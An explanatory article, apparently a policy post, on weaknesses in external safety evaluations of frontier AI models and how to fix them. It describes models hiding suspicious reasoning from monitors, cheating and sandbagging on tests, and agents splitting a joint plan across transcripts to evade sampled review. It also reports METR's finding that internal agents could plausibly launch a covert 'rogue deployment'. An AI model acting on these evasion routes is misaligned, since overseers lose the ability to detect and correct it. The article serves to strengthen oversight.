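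Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to leave that reasoning out of what it writes, so evaluators who report finding nothing suspicious should state whether the developer's training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. OpenAI says it avoids such penalties, and METR counts this in OpenAI's favour. Evaluators should also compare the reasoning with records that the model can't edit, such as network logs. O'Brien wants governments to check that developers meet minimum standards for readable reasoning, since competition may push them towards designs that lack it.

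### Too many transcripts and too many agents

METR's reviewers don't closely read every one of the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR staff also look for others by hand, and several people then check the flagged runs. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. In the Hugging Face investigation, which involved far more text, AI agents did much of the reading.

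When an AI screens transcripts, nobody knows how many bad runs it failed to flag. Evaluators can estimate this by hiding known examples among the transcripts. If the screening catches 80% of the hidden examples and also finds 40 real cases, the true number of real cases is probably about 50. METR's MALT dataset, which contains natural and prompted examples of cheating and sandbagging, could supply the hidden examples. Real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones, so people should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. A report that mentions AI review but gives no detection rate deserves less trust when it concludes that something never happened.

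Reading a random sample of transcripts is much less effective when agents work together. Suppose the evidence of a joint plan is split between two transcripts, each harmless on its own, and reviewers read a random 5% of all transcripts. The chance that they read both is 0.05², or 1 in 400. Evaluators would do better to trace the messages and files that pass between agents and then review all the transcripts from a connected group. They should also report how many agents ran at once and whether they could communicate, because a favourable test of one agent is weak evidence about how hundreds will behave together.

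### Models that change after the test, or never come out

Developers often keep adjusting a model until its release. OpenAI changed what the two GPT-6.2 models would refuse after it found that they had become easier to jailbreak. The change was meant to make them safer, but an evaluator who had already finished testing would have described earlier versions of the models. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview also applies to an early version, which METR tested in March 2026.

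An evaluation may not apply to the released model if the report calls the tested version "early" or "preview", or doesn't identify the exact version. Evaluators can repeat their main tests on the final model, and they can also state how much change their conclusion allows for. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessed OpenAI's further development over the next six months, assuming no sudden break in the trend. This is more useful than an assessment of a single version, but it fails when progress speeds up, as METR later found it had at Anthropic.

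A test before release may still come too late if the company's staff are already using the model. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

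Readers should check when staff began using a model as well as when it was released. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. The obvious remedy is to require an evaluation before wide internal use begins and to update the evaluation on a fixed schedule, even when the company releases nothing.

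### Where more access would help

| Problem | What more access would fix | What still needs better science |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Outsiders could use the developer's tools for suppressing it | A way to confirm that the model really believes the situation is real |
| Weak elicitation | Larger budgets and the developer's best scaffolds | A reliable estimate of how far a score would still rise |
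| Cheating and easy tests | Complete records of every run | Long tasks that are hard to cheat on and fair to score |
| Incomplete reasoning | Records of how training treated the reasoning | A dependable way to detect intentions that the model doesn't write down |
| Scale | Full logs, including messages between agents | AI reviewers whose error rate on real cases is known |
| Changes after testing | The final version and a list of changes | A way to predict which small changes matter |
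| Internal use | Testing before staff start using the model | Very little |

The two timing problems are the easiest to address. A developer already knows when it changes a model or gives it to staff, so it could promise to tell evaluators each time and let them repeat their main tests. Awareness and incomplete reasoning are much harder to address, because an evaluator can have full access to a model's activations without knowing what they mean. METR had similar difficulty interpreting Anthropic's internal data.

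Until the science improves, developers should leave a margin for error. If a model recognised half of its alignment tests as tests, or if its hacking scores were still rising when the testing budget ran out, the developer should choose safeguards suited to a somewhat more dangerous model than evaluators measured.
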